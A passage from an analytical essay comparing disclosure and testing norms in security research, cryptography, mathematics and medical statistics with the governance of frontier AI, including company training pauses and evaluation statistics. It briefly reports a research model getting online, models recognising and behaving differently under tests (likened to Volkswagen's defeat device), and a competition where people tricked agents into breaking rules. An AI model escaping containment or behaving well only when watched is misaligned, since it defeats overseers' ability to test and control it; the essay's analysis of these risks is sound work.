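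A more useful test is what a person gives up by making a statement. A chief executive who warns of danger and keeps building gives weak evidence of sincerity, because someone who didn't believe the warning might do the same. Jacob Coxon's resignation is stronger evidence. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) recounts that Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic because, he wrote, the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Giving up a well-paid job shows that a person is sincere, but not that they are right. People who leave are also likely to be more worried than those who stay, so the public would be wrong to treat them as typical of the field.

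Academics such as Bengio have fewer financial ties to the companies, but they have less access and may also benefit if governments spend more on safety research. The best evidence would be agreement between academics and company scientists. The September paper partly provides this, because company scientists signed it alongside Hinton and Bengio.

### Company pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model got online. In "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026), the company reported that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds.

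Anthropic delayed training its next model as a precaution. On 30 November Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to improve alignment (making models behave as people intend) and make the model harder to steal, and said no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the delay could grow if Anthropic was not satisfied by January, and that more than 100 employees were moving from building models to safety and security work. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. Eleven days earlier the company had completed a record stock offering that raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The rise in the share price suggests that investors didn't expect the delay to cost much, although other news may have moved it too.

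Unlike the scientists who advised on the hydrogen bomb, the people who decided on these pauses controlled the work. But the pauses differ from Asilomar in most other ways. In 1974 scientists at competing laboratories stopped the same experiments at the same time, and an international meeting of their peers agreed on the terms for resuming. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped at different times, for their own reasons, while their rivals continued. Each company also decides for itself when to resume, and its chief executive can change the policy next month. No researcher elsewhere has to follow it, and no one loses a grant or a job for ignoring it. A professional norm would still apply to an engineer who moved from Anthropic to a rival, but Anthropic's delay would not.

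In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei does explain how one company's practices can spread. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. This has some recent support, since OpenAI announced agreements with outside evaluators about a month after Anthropic gave such evaluators employee-like access. But letting in a few evaluators is a small sacrifice compared with slowing down, and it doesn't put a rival ahead.

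Amodei wants a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days on its own, about a fifth as long. For a company that produced three such models a year, the 14-day waits would add up to at most six weeks, while those under the proposed law would add up to six to nine months. The real delay would be shorter in both cases because companies could do other work in the meantime.

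Amodei rejects a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The same fear moved Truman, and it is harder to answer now. Fermi and Rabi could point out that a hydrogen bomb test could be detected from abroad, whereas a company or state can improve a model inside an ordinary-looking data centre. One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties.

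American companies can't easily fix this by agreeing among themselves. The Supreme Court ruled in a 1978 case involving engineers that danger to the public doesn't excuse an agreement not to compete, and a pact between rival developers to delay their models could be challenged on the same grounds. The Asilomar scientists faced little risk of such a challenge because they weren't selling anything. Developers would probably need a law, or at least the government's approval, before they could safely agree to a delay.

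## Rules for releasing findings: security researchers, cryptographers and mathematicians

Security researchers, who look for flaws in software, have got rival companies to meet deadlines without a law or an agreement between the companies. The researchers need no licence, and no board can bar them from the work. They rely on a custom called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the software should prevent, such as reading other people's files.

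Someone who finds a vulnerability reports it privately to the software's maker, with enough detail to reproduce it. The two agree on a publication date and keep the flaw secret until then, an arrangement called an embargo. The maker writes a fix and may send it early to companies that distribute the software, so that their customers can install it on the agreed date. On that date the maker releases the fix, and the finder publishes an account of the flaw and gets the credit. If the maker has done nothing by then, the finder publishes anyway.

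The custom works because researchers can threaten to publish. A software maker that ignores a security researcher can expect its customers to learn that they are vulnerable, and why. OpenAI's wellbeing advisers had no comparable right to publish.

### How 90 days became normal

In the 1990s many companies ignored private reports of security flaws, so some researchers posted full details on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq. That got flaws fixed, but attackers read the lists too. In 2000 the CERT Coordination Center, a US body that passes reports on to software makers, set a default wait of 45 days before publication. Companies still fought some disclosures. In 2005 the researcher Michael Lynn resigned from his employer so he could give a talk about a weakness in Cisco's internet routers, and both companies went to court to silence him.

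In 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. The team gave every software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled fix, despite Microsoft's request to wait. Microsoft complained publicly that customers would suffer. Google kept the 90-day deadline, but a month later it added a grace period of up to 14 days for makers with a fix nearly ready. In 2021 it began withholding technical details for 30 days after a fix so that users had time to install it.

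The 90-day deadline was the same for everyone and easy to check, though nobody had derived it from a theory. Project Zero reported in 2020 that makers had fixed about 98% of its findings within the deadline. It later reported that the average fix took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. These are Google's own figures, and makers may have been getting faster anyway, but the record is still much better than anything researchers achieved through requests alone in the 1990s.

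Security researchers gained some legal standing only after their custom of reporting flaws had taken hold. Since 2020 US federal agencies have had to publish a policy for receiving such reports, and in 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. Physicians, by contrast, got their licence first and used it to control practice.

### When AI finds the flaws

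Google applied its rule to flaws found by AI. In 2024, Big Sleep, an AI agent that Project Zero built with Google DeepMind, found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the developers fixed it the same day. Anthropic also adopted a 90-day default for flaws that its models find, and has people check serious findings before it reports them. OpenAI's 2025 policy set no fixed deadline because the company reasoned that harder flaws may need longer cooperation. That is easier on volunteers who maintain free software, but it removes the deadline pressure that made the custom work.

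Volume is the bigger problem. In April 2026, Anthropic said its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities and that more than 99% of them were still unfixed. A deadline designed for one skilled person's findings becomes hard to meet when a model can produce a year's worth in a week. Bad reports also use up maintainers' time. In January 2026, the developers of curl, a widely used tool for moving data, stopped paying for reported flaws after a flood of worthless AI-written reports.

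Anthropic responded by applying the embargo to the model itself. It kept Mythos Preview off general sale and first gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. This is probably the clearest case of a professional community's custom shaping the release of a frontier model. But Anthropic made the decision alone, and if it had reversed it, no outsider would have had a secret to publish in response.

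### The PHP leak

In October 2026 two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, put the custom under strain. An attacker could use them to run code on a website's server without logging in. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) summarises a frank history published by the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language. An outside audit found signs of one flaw in 2024. PHP's security team worked by consensus and could not agree on a fix, because each option might break other people's software and nobody had yet shown how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Work stalled and restarted for months.

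Researchers then began auditing PHP with tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 11 August one of these researchers, from the security firm Calif, reported the flaws and made their full impact clear. The foundation made the fix its top priority and released it on 21 October. That took 71 days, so Project Zero would have had no reason to publish before the fix. Much of the delay since 2024 came before anyone had set a date.

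In the last two days, rumours spread on social media, and Calif mistakenly published a video of the attack working. A forum user broke the embargo without knowing there was one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. The foundation brought its announcement forward by a day. Early on 21 October Chainguard, which supplies secure copies of free software and had received the fix in advance, published it before the official release. Attackers could then study the fix to work out the flaw while most users were still waiting.

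Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of attacks justified breaking the embargo. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that the reports didn't hold up. Amazon then announced that its decoy systems had recorded an attempted attack on 17 October (Tsai 2026, *PHP2Shell*). This gives Lorenc's worry more support than Barnes allowed, but it doesn't justify Chainguard protecting its own customers at everyone else's expense when it could have pressed the foundation to release the fix to everyone sooner.

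Many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. Irei (2026) later asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. That doesn't settle Irei's question, because sites that went offline or updated within hours were harder to attack.

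The episode casts more doubt on the length of embargoes than on the custom itself. An embargo protects users only while nobody else finds the flaw. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), the RAND researchers Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied more than 200 secret exploits and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such flaws within a year. At that rate, an outsider has about a 1% chance of finding a given flaw during a 71-day embargo. But OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits all found the same PHP flaws during their own audits. PHP is an unusually attractive target, so one case isn't enough to estimate a new rate. Still, if several friendly teams with AI can find a flaw in the same year, a hostile team probably can too, and 90 days may be too long for the worst flaws in the most popular software.

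The custom also does not protect people who never install the fix. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000 used old versions that the project no longer fixes.

Breaking an embargo carries no formal penalty, but researchers can respond by giving the offender later notice of future flaws. In 2017 the makers of OpenBSD, an operating system, fixed a Wi-Fi flaw well before the agreed date. The researcher who found it had reluctantly allowed this, but afterwards decided to tell them later about future flaws. PHP's developers could do the same to Chainguard, which would hurt a company whose business is fixing flaws quickly.

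### Cryptographers and the NSA

Coordinated disclosure assumes that a flawed product has a maker who can fix it. No single maker can fix a weakness in the mathematics behind a common encryption method. Every bank, browser and government using it has to switch to another method, which takes years. Spies can also record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once they find a way, so the switch may come too late to protect old secrets.

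A large quantum computer could break much of today's encryption, and many organisations were already switching to encryption meant to resist one. The US standards body NIST published the first of these "post-quantum" standards in 2024, after cryptographers had tested the candidates by attacking them in public. In 2022 two Belgian researchers broke a candidate called SIKE in about an hour on an ordinary computer, before many people depended on it.

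AI companies at first followed this open tradition. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and an improved attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected a system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing was ideal because the world was choosing new methods anyway and AI could expose the bad ones. On 30 November Anthropic published more attacks, on lattice-based methods, which underlie some of the post-quantum standards.

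Anthropic and OpenAI had also kept a finding quiet. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three companies, including Google to a lesser extent, had privately told the government that they were making much faster progress than expected. They hadn't broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, urged an immediate move to post-quantum methods.

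The next day the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, noted that neither the companies nor the agency had confirmed the request. VandeHei also reported a request to pause, but was unsure whether every company had complied. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported that the NSA disputed these accounts on 8 December. What the NSA asked for remains unclear, because the two reports relied largely on unnamed sources and an agency can influence research without a formal request.

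In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the two companies said that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly told the government and saw no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They did not announce a pause, but they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also planned to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had originally intended. A 90-day deadline set on the day of the statement would fall on 5 March, possibly before the two companies had protected even their own systems.

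The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The day before, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) had distinguished careful disclosure from slower research, which the word "pause" conflates. She wants AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers to coordinate on when and how researchers disclose discoveries that threaten systems in use. But she opposes slowing the research itself, since a mathematical discovery won't stay inside one country or a few laboratories. In her view, people can trust a method of encryption only because experts have tried hard to break it.

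Goldwasser's argument is strongest if rivals are close behind. If an attack needs a model and a budget that only two or three companies have, a pause could give defenders useful time and leave less for a thief to take. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work. But defenders have to use the time, and the December findings gave the NSA a reason to hurry everyone along. Goldwasser is probably right about research, provided that the companies can guard what they find. She also co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells a form of encryption that usually relies on lattices, so her reassuring view of Anthropic's lattice attacks is worth checking with someone else. Her role there has little bearing on her case for disclosure.

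The NSA wanted a say over the publication of cryptography research, and in 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors send papers to the agency for review before publishing them. Review was voluntary, and open publication soon became normal anyway because academics could do the work without the agency's help.

This time the researchers work for companies, and outside cryptographers can't see what they found. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, called the disclosure messy. Neither the companies nor the government had identified the affected standards, and rumours spread online that banks were days from disaster. The companies could have let a few independent cryptographers examine the findings under a secrecy agreement and say publicly whether "no immediate threat" was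 fair. Instead, the public has to rely for that assessment on the companies that made the discovery and a codebreaking agency.

### Mathematicians and the race to solve problems

Mathematicians have even less control over how findings are released, despite their great prestige. By the summer of 2026, AI models were solving well-known open problems, and companies were announcing the results as proof of their models' ability. Quanta Magazine reported in "What does authorship mean in the age of AI?" (November 2026) that thousands of mathematicians had signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans.

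On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a sharper statement. AI had solved one of the field's biggest problems a week earlier, according to Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. Tao (2026) explained in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that the medallists drafted the text within about a week and skipped the wider consultation behind the Leiden Declaration because they thought the matter urgent.

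They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but they objected to treating those problems as benchmarks. Mathematicians who solve a famous problem usually develop new methods, which others then simplify until students can learn them. A company that only wants to pass a benchmark can get the answer without contributing any of this. *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告：AI与数学正在出现"严重错位"* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 第一财经, reports that the medallists also objected that companies had rushed out some results without writing them up properly or citing earlier work, which raised questions of plagiarism. They also worried about students, who learn to do research by struggling with problems that a machine can now answer at once.

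The statement had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, but Tim Gowers, also a Fields medallist, published his reasons for not signing. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes a reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who predicted that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He argued that mathematicians had already accepted computer-assisted proofs and arguments too long for any one person to absorb, and could learn to interpret an AI's proofs in the same way. He is right that standards of proof change, but the medallists were complaining mainly about haste, and a proof that takes many people to understand needs more time after its release.

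On 29 September an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, issued guidance titled "Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics" (cited in *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, 2026). A week later OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results at once. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, which he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks each step, and Lean's community certified it the next day (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026, "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis"). Reading it at one line a second without sleep would take 197 days. Five days later a 76,000-line version followed, which would take about 21 hours.

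Practices have changed somewhat. Quanta reported that by late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions. That is roughly the openness the mathematicians wanted, though the figure must partly reflect the growing use of AI. However, the companies have not accepted the Leiden rule on credit. OpenAI signs papers as a company, and Anthropic lists Claude as the author. Both still use famous problems to show what their models can do.

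The mathematicians were asking other people to slow down, unlike the biologists before Asilomar, who had postponed their own experiments. They also had little to withhold, because the company holds the finished proof they want delayed, whereas a security researcher holds a secret that the company wants kept quiet and can release it on a set date. Mathematicians' prestige once gave them a stronger position, because a proof counted for little until expert referees had accepted it. Lean can now check whether a proof is correct, so a company needs the experts mainly to explain why it matters.

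Mathematicians could refuse to write new test problems for AI companies, work that some have done for pay. That would inconvenience the companies, but they could still use the most famous open problems, which have been in print for decades and which anyone may attempt.

Mathematicians could also follow the security researchers and ask for a specific number of days, rather than for a change of values as the medallists did. A company that has solved a known problem could tell the people working on it, give them 90 days to study the proof and check the citations, and then publish with their commentary. Anyone could see whether it had kept to the schedule. Companies might accept this for the goodwill, since a three-month delay would do them little harm unless a rival was about to announce the same proof. In that case the company would probably publish at once, and the mathematicians couldn't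 stop it because they would have no secret of their own to use as leverage.

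## Tests and what they prove: statisticians from drug trials to AI evaluation

Lean can check a mathematical proof, but no program can check a claim that a drug works or an AI model is safe. Those claims have to be tested, and people argue about what the results show. In medicine, statisticians have had a strong say in those arguments for more than sixty years, although they need no licence and few patients could name a statistician.

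### The polio trial

The statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who later helped link smoking to lung cancer, designed the first modern randomised trial. *Past, present, and future of Phase 3 vaccine trial design* dates it to 1946, when Britain's Medical Research Council tested the antibiotic streptomycin against tuberculosis. In a randomised trial, researchers use chance to decide who gets the treatment. This tends to even out differences between the groups, including ones nobody has thought of, and it lets statisticians calculate how big a gap in results chance alone could produce.

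In 1954 American health officials used the method on a much larger scale to test Jonas Salk's polio vaccine on schoolchildren. Polio was frightening but uncommon, and the number of cases swung widely from year to year. The statistician Paul Meier points out in *The Biggest Public Health Experiment Ever* that reported cases fell by more than two-thirds between 1931 and 1932, so a useless vaccine introduced in 1931 would have looked highly effective. The trial also had to be huge. If a vaccine halved a rate of 50 cases per 100,000, a trial with 40,000 children in each group would have about 20 cases among the unvaccinated and 10 among the vaccinated, a difference that chance could easily produce.

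The organisers first planned to offer the vaccine to second-graders and compare them with first- and third-graders. Some health departments objected that a doctor unsure whether a feverish child had polio would ask if the child had had the vaccine, and the answer might influence the diagnosis. Families who volunteered might also differ from those who didn't. These departments refused to take part unless volunteers got either the vaccine or salt water at random, and neither the families nor the diagnosing doctors knew which. The American Council on Science and Health's *Testing the Polio Vaccine* reports that the statisticians on the advisory panel insisted on this design, the clinicians assumed the simpler one, and the public health officials settled the disagreement. About half the areas used each design.

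In the randomised areas, doctors reported polio in 82 of 200,745 vaccinated children and 162 of 201,229 who got salt water. Paralytic cases numbered 33 and 115, a reduction of 71%. The simpler design would have shown a reduction of only 62%, because volunteers were at greater risk. Paralytic polio struck 57 per 100,000 of those given salt water, but only 36 per 100,000 of the children in the same areas who had no injections. Volunteers tended to be better off, and children in cleaner homes were less likely to have caught the virus harmlessly as babies.

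After the vaccine went on general sale, a few lots turned out to contain live virus and gave children polio, and officials halted distribution for several months. The trial had shown that the vaccine worked, but it could not show that lots the manufacturers hadn't yet made would be safe.

### A regulator that could refuse

For decades the AMA's Council on Drugs set testing standards that companies could ignore, and the FDA gradually took over that role. Until 1962 a company could sell a new drug 60 days after filing an application unless the agency objected. Then thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. In October 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a drug worked before selling it, with evidence from "adequate and well-controlled" studies. Robert Temple, a senior official at the FDA, later called this "a revolutionary requirement".

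The law also applied to drugs already on sale. The Fourth Circuit's *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (1972) concerned Lutrexin, a drug approved ten years before the law changed. The appeals court ruled that the drug's maker deserved a hearing. The Supreme Court agreed in 1973 but also upheld the FDA's rules on what counted as a well-controlled study. The agency's review of drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 eventually found about 1,000 of some 3,400 products ineffective.

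Statisticians had more power in 1963 than in 1961 because a company that ignored them could no longer sell its drug, not because they had become more persuasive. The polio trial had worked the same way on a smaller scale, since health departments could keep their schools out of it.

In 1998 regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on a guideline called ICH E9, *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*. Under the guideline, a company should choose the main outcome and the main analysis before anyone sees the results, so that nobody can search the data afterwards for a flattering comparison. A qualified and experienced statistician should also take responsibility for the statistical work. This is close to an engineer's responsibility for a sealed design, except that the statistician has no licence that can be revoked.

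Many large trials also have an independent monitoring committee, usually with a statistician on it, which sees the results while everyone else remains blind. In December 2006 the committee for a trial of torcetrapib, a Pfizer cholesterol drug, saw 82 deaths among patients taking it and 51 in the comparison group. If the drug had made no difference, a gap that wide would arise only about 1 time in 100. The committee recommended stopping the trial, and Pfizer abandoned the drug at once. Statisticians demand stronger evidence when a committee checks the data early, because repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. A committee that checked five times, and stopped whenever a gap that large had only a 1 in 20 chance of arising by luck, would stop about 14% of trials of drugs that did nothing.

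Monitoring committees only make recommendations, but a company that ignored them would have to explain why to the regulator whose approval it needed. Florida gives statisticians a similar position on the commission that reviews hurricane models. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires frontier AI developers to get approval before releasing a model, so a company can publish a weak test and release the model anyway.

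### Sally Clark

Statisticians have much less influence where nobody has to consult them. In 1999 an English jury convicted Sally Clark, a solicitor, of murdering her two baby sons. The paediatrician Roy Meadow had testified that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. He got this by squaring 1 in 8,543, the estimated chance of one such death.

Squaring is valid only if the two deaths are independent, as two coin tosses are. Brothers share genes and a home, so one cot death may make another more likely. If the first death made the second ten times as likely, the figure would be about 1 in 7.3 million. In an October 2001 statement, the Royal Statistical Society (2001) expressed concern about the misuse of statistics in the courts. The Law Gazette's *Odds boost for Clark* reported that the society called Meadow's approach, in general, "statistically invalid".

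Even a correct figure would not have been the chance that Clark was innocent. Two cot deaths in one family and the murder of two babies by their mother are both rare, and the jury needed to know which was rarer. Times Higher Education's *Acquittal was just a chance in 73 million* describes how the mathematician Ray Hill made that comparison and wrote a paper titled "Why Sally Clark is, probably, innocent".

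Clark had already lost her first appeal when the Society's president wrote to the Lord Chancellor, who then headed the English judiciary, in January 2002 (Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002)). The statisticians helped to keep the case in public view, but her second appeal succeeded a year later mainly because the prosecution's pathologist had not disclosed tests that found bacteria in the younger boy's body. The judges added that the statistical argument would probably have been enough to overturn the convictions if Clark's lawyers had made it fully.

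The philosopher Neven Sesardic has argued that the statisticians' own advice on the case was flawed at each of its three steps. Even if he is right about how to weigh murder against cot death, the 1 in 73 million figure assumed that the two deaths were independent, which the prosecution had not shown.

Meadow was a famous paediatrician, and his credibility in medicine carried over to a calculation outside his expertise. The General Medical Council struck him off in 2005, but the High Court reversed the decision the next year. The Royal Statistical Society still has no right to be heard in criminal trials. In 2022 it asked lawyers and courts to consult professional statisticians when health workers are accused of murdering patients, according to its *RSS publishes report on dealing with uncertainty in medical "murder" cases*.

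### Scoring teachers in Houston

American school districts began using "value-added" models to estimate how much each teacher raised pupils' test scores. These models predict pupils' scores from their earlier results and attribute the difference between actual and predicted scores to the teacher. Houston used one from the software company SAS, and for several years pupils' results made up half of a teacher's appraisal.

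In April 2014 the American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* warned that teachers' value-added scores have large standard errors, so they vary a lot by chance. Most studies attributed only 1% to 14% of the variation in pupils' scores to teachers. The evidence that value-added scores predict later results came from districts where the scores carried low stakes, and it might not hold where jobs depended on them. But the association said it did not mean to "promote or condemn specific uses".

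Opponents of value-added models cited the ASA statement as a condemnation. The Shanker Institute's *A Quick Look At The ASA Statement On Value-Added* rejected that reading. SAS's *Advocating for a robust value-added implementation* (2014) replied that the company's models already largely followed the statement's recommendations.

A month after the statement came out, seven Houston teachers and their union sued the district, citing the association among other experts. Houston treated a teacher as ineffective if the score, divided by its standard error, was −2 or lower. Even with an unbiased model, about 23 in every 1,000 exactly average teachers would fall at or below that line each year by chance.

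The association's criticisms played almost no part in the ruling, and Judge Stephen Smith's *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) for the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas never mentions the association. He rejected the claim that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational basis for decisions, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". He drew on a Tennessee ruling in which the judge had reasoned that 68% confidence must be good enough, since a civil trial needs only 51%. A statistician would object that a 68% confidence level is how often, over many uses, the method's range would contain the true value, not the chance that a particular teacher is bad.

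The teachers won on secrecy instead. Smith let their claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. SAS treated its software as a trade secret, the district did not check the scores, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce them even with more access than a teacher would get. An error in one teacher's score could also change everyone else's. Smith compared the teachers' situation to an earlier case in which air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory had destroyed the samples.

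The two sides settled that October (Loewus, 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*). According to the American Federation of Teachers, Houston agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge. The right to check their scores helped the teachers more than the doubts raised by the country's leading statistical society.

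### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose a developer tests an AI model 300 times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − p)^300. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the model fails no more than about 1% of the time. After n clean tests, the upper bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The same rule gives the 1.2% bound for Utah's prescription software after 250 clean renewals.

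A failure rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures a day in a product that handles a million conversations a day. To show that a model fails less than once in a million tries, a developer would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

Using the upper bound as an estimate of the failure rate can lead to bad decisions. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that it is "better to be candid than conservative". For example, suppose an old model failed 150 times in 30,000 trials (0.5%) and a new one had no failures in 300. Someone who compared the old model's 0.5% with the new one's upper bound of 1% would keep the old model, although the new one is probably safer.

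A Bayesian analysis combines the test results with what people believed beforehand and gives an average estimate instead of a limit. If the analyst starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, the estimate for the new model is 0.33%. The Jeffreys prior, another common "neutral" starting point, gives 0.17%. Winkler and colleagues therefore prefer to start from real information, such as how similar products have performed.

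### Attackers, new conditions and models that recognise a test

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble the situations the model will meet in use. Test questions are often not independent. If 300 prompts consist of 30 questions, each worded ten ways, they may be worth little more than 30 trials, which would raise the bound to about 10%. Treating them as 300 independent trials would repeat Meadow's mistake of treating two brothers' deaths as unrelated.

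Attackers deliberately look for prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Suppose that 1 prompt in 100,000 does. A test of 300 random prompts has a 0.3% chance of including one, but an attacker who tries 10,000 a day will find one in about ten days and can then reuse it or post it online. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou and colleagues, describes a 2025 competition in which people made 1.8 million attempts to trick 22 AI agents into breaking their rules. About 60,000 succeeded, and most agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. To judge the risk from attackers, a developer needs to know how much effort a break-in takes, which a failure rate on ordinary prompts doesn't measure.

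Conditions also change after a test. Developers may test a model on short English conversations and then connect it to email and bank accounts, or sell it in countries where people use it in other languages. The polio trial had the same limit, since its results did not apply to the faulty lots that came later.

Unlike a vaccine, an AI model can sometimes tell when it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models transcripts of tests and of real use. When shown one of each, the best model picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The International AI Safety Report later found that models increasingly behave differently when they recognise a test. If a model recognised 90% of a developer's 300 tests and behaved well in those only because it recognised them, only the other 30 would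 count, and the bound would again be 10%. If it recognised all of them, the 300 clean results would show nothing about its behaviour in use.

Volkswagen deliberately programmed its diesel cars to detect an emissions test and turn the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some models emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the company by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. The nearest equivalent for AI is to check a sample of real conversations, as OpenAI did for its mental health work, though this can only be done once the model is in use.

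Drug trials deal with a similar problem by blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. AI testers can try to make a test look like ordinary use, but they can't be sure that a model hasn't detected a difference they missed.

### How AI evaluations measure up

Statistical practice in AI is weak but improving. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers on AI benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in their comparisons. Without them, a reader can't tell whether a two-point difference in scores is due to chance.

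METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, does publish error bars. It measures the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model can complete half the time. In November 2025 it estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top is about 11 times the bottom, so quoting only the middle figure would make the measurement look far more precise than it was.

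Developers often test a model once per question, which hides how consistent it is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions came in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. They averaged 85.8% when a family counted as solved only if the model was right across repeated tries and all four variants.

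Consistency matters because a small error rate adds up. If a model has a 97% chance of getting each step of a job right, and the steps are independent, it has only a 54% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake. The benchmark doesn't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Google's researchers kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries. That makes the set harder for AI than a random sample of easy questions. The researchers did publish 95% intervals for the gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably.

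The best-designed recent test of a dangerous AI ability is a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It included 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, who spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that model steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models with safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet alone. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know who had used AI.

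Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are compatible with AI cutting novices' chances of success by three-quarters and with AI more than doubling them, so "no significant difference" does not mean that AI made no difference.

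Other results suggest a modest benefit. On the task of keeping human cells alive, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a gap just short of statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That estimate is weaker evidence than the main result because they chose the analysis after the trial.

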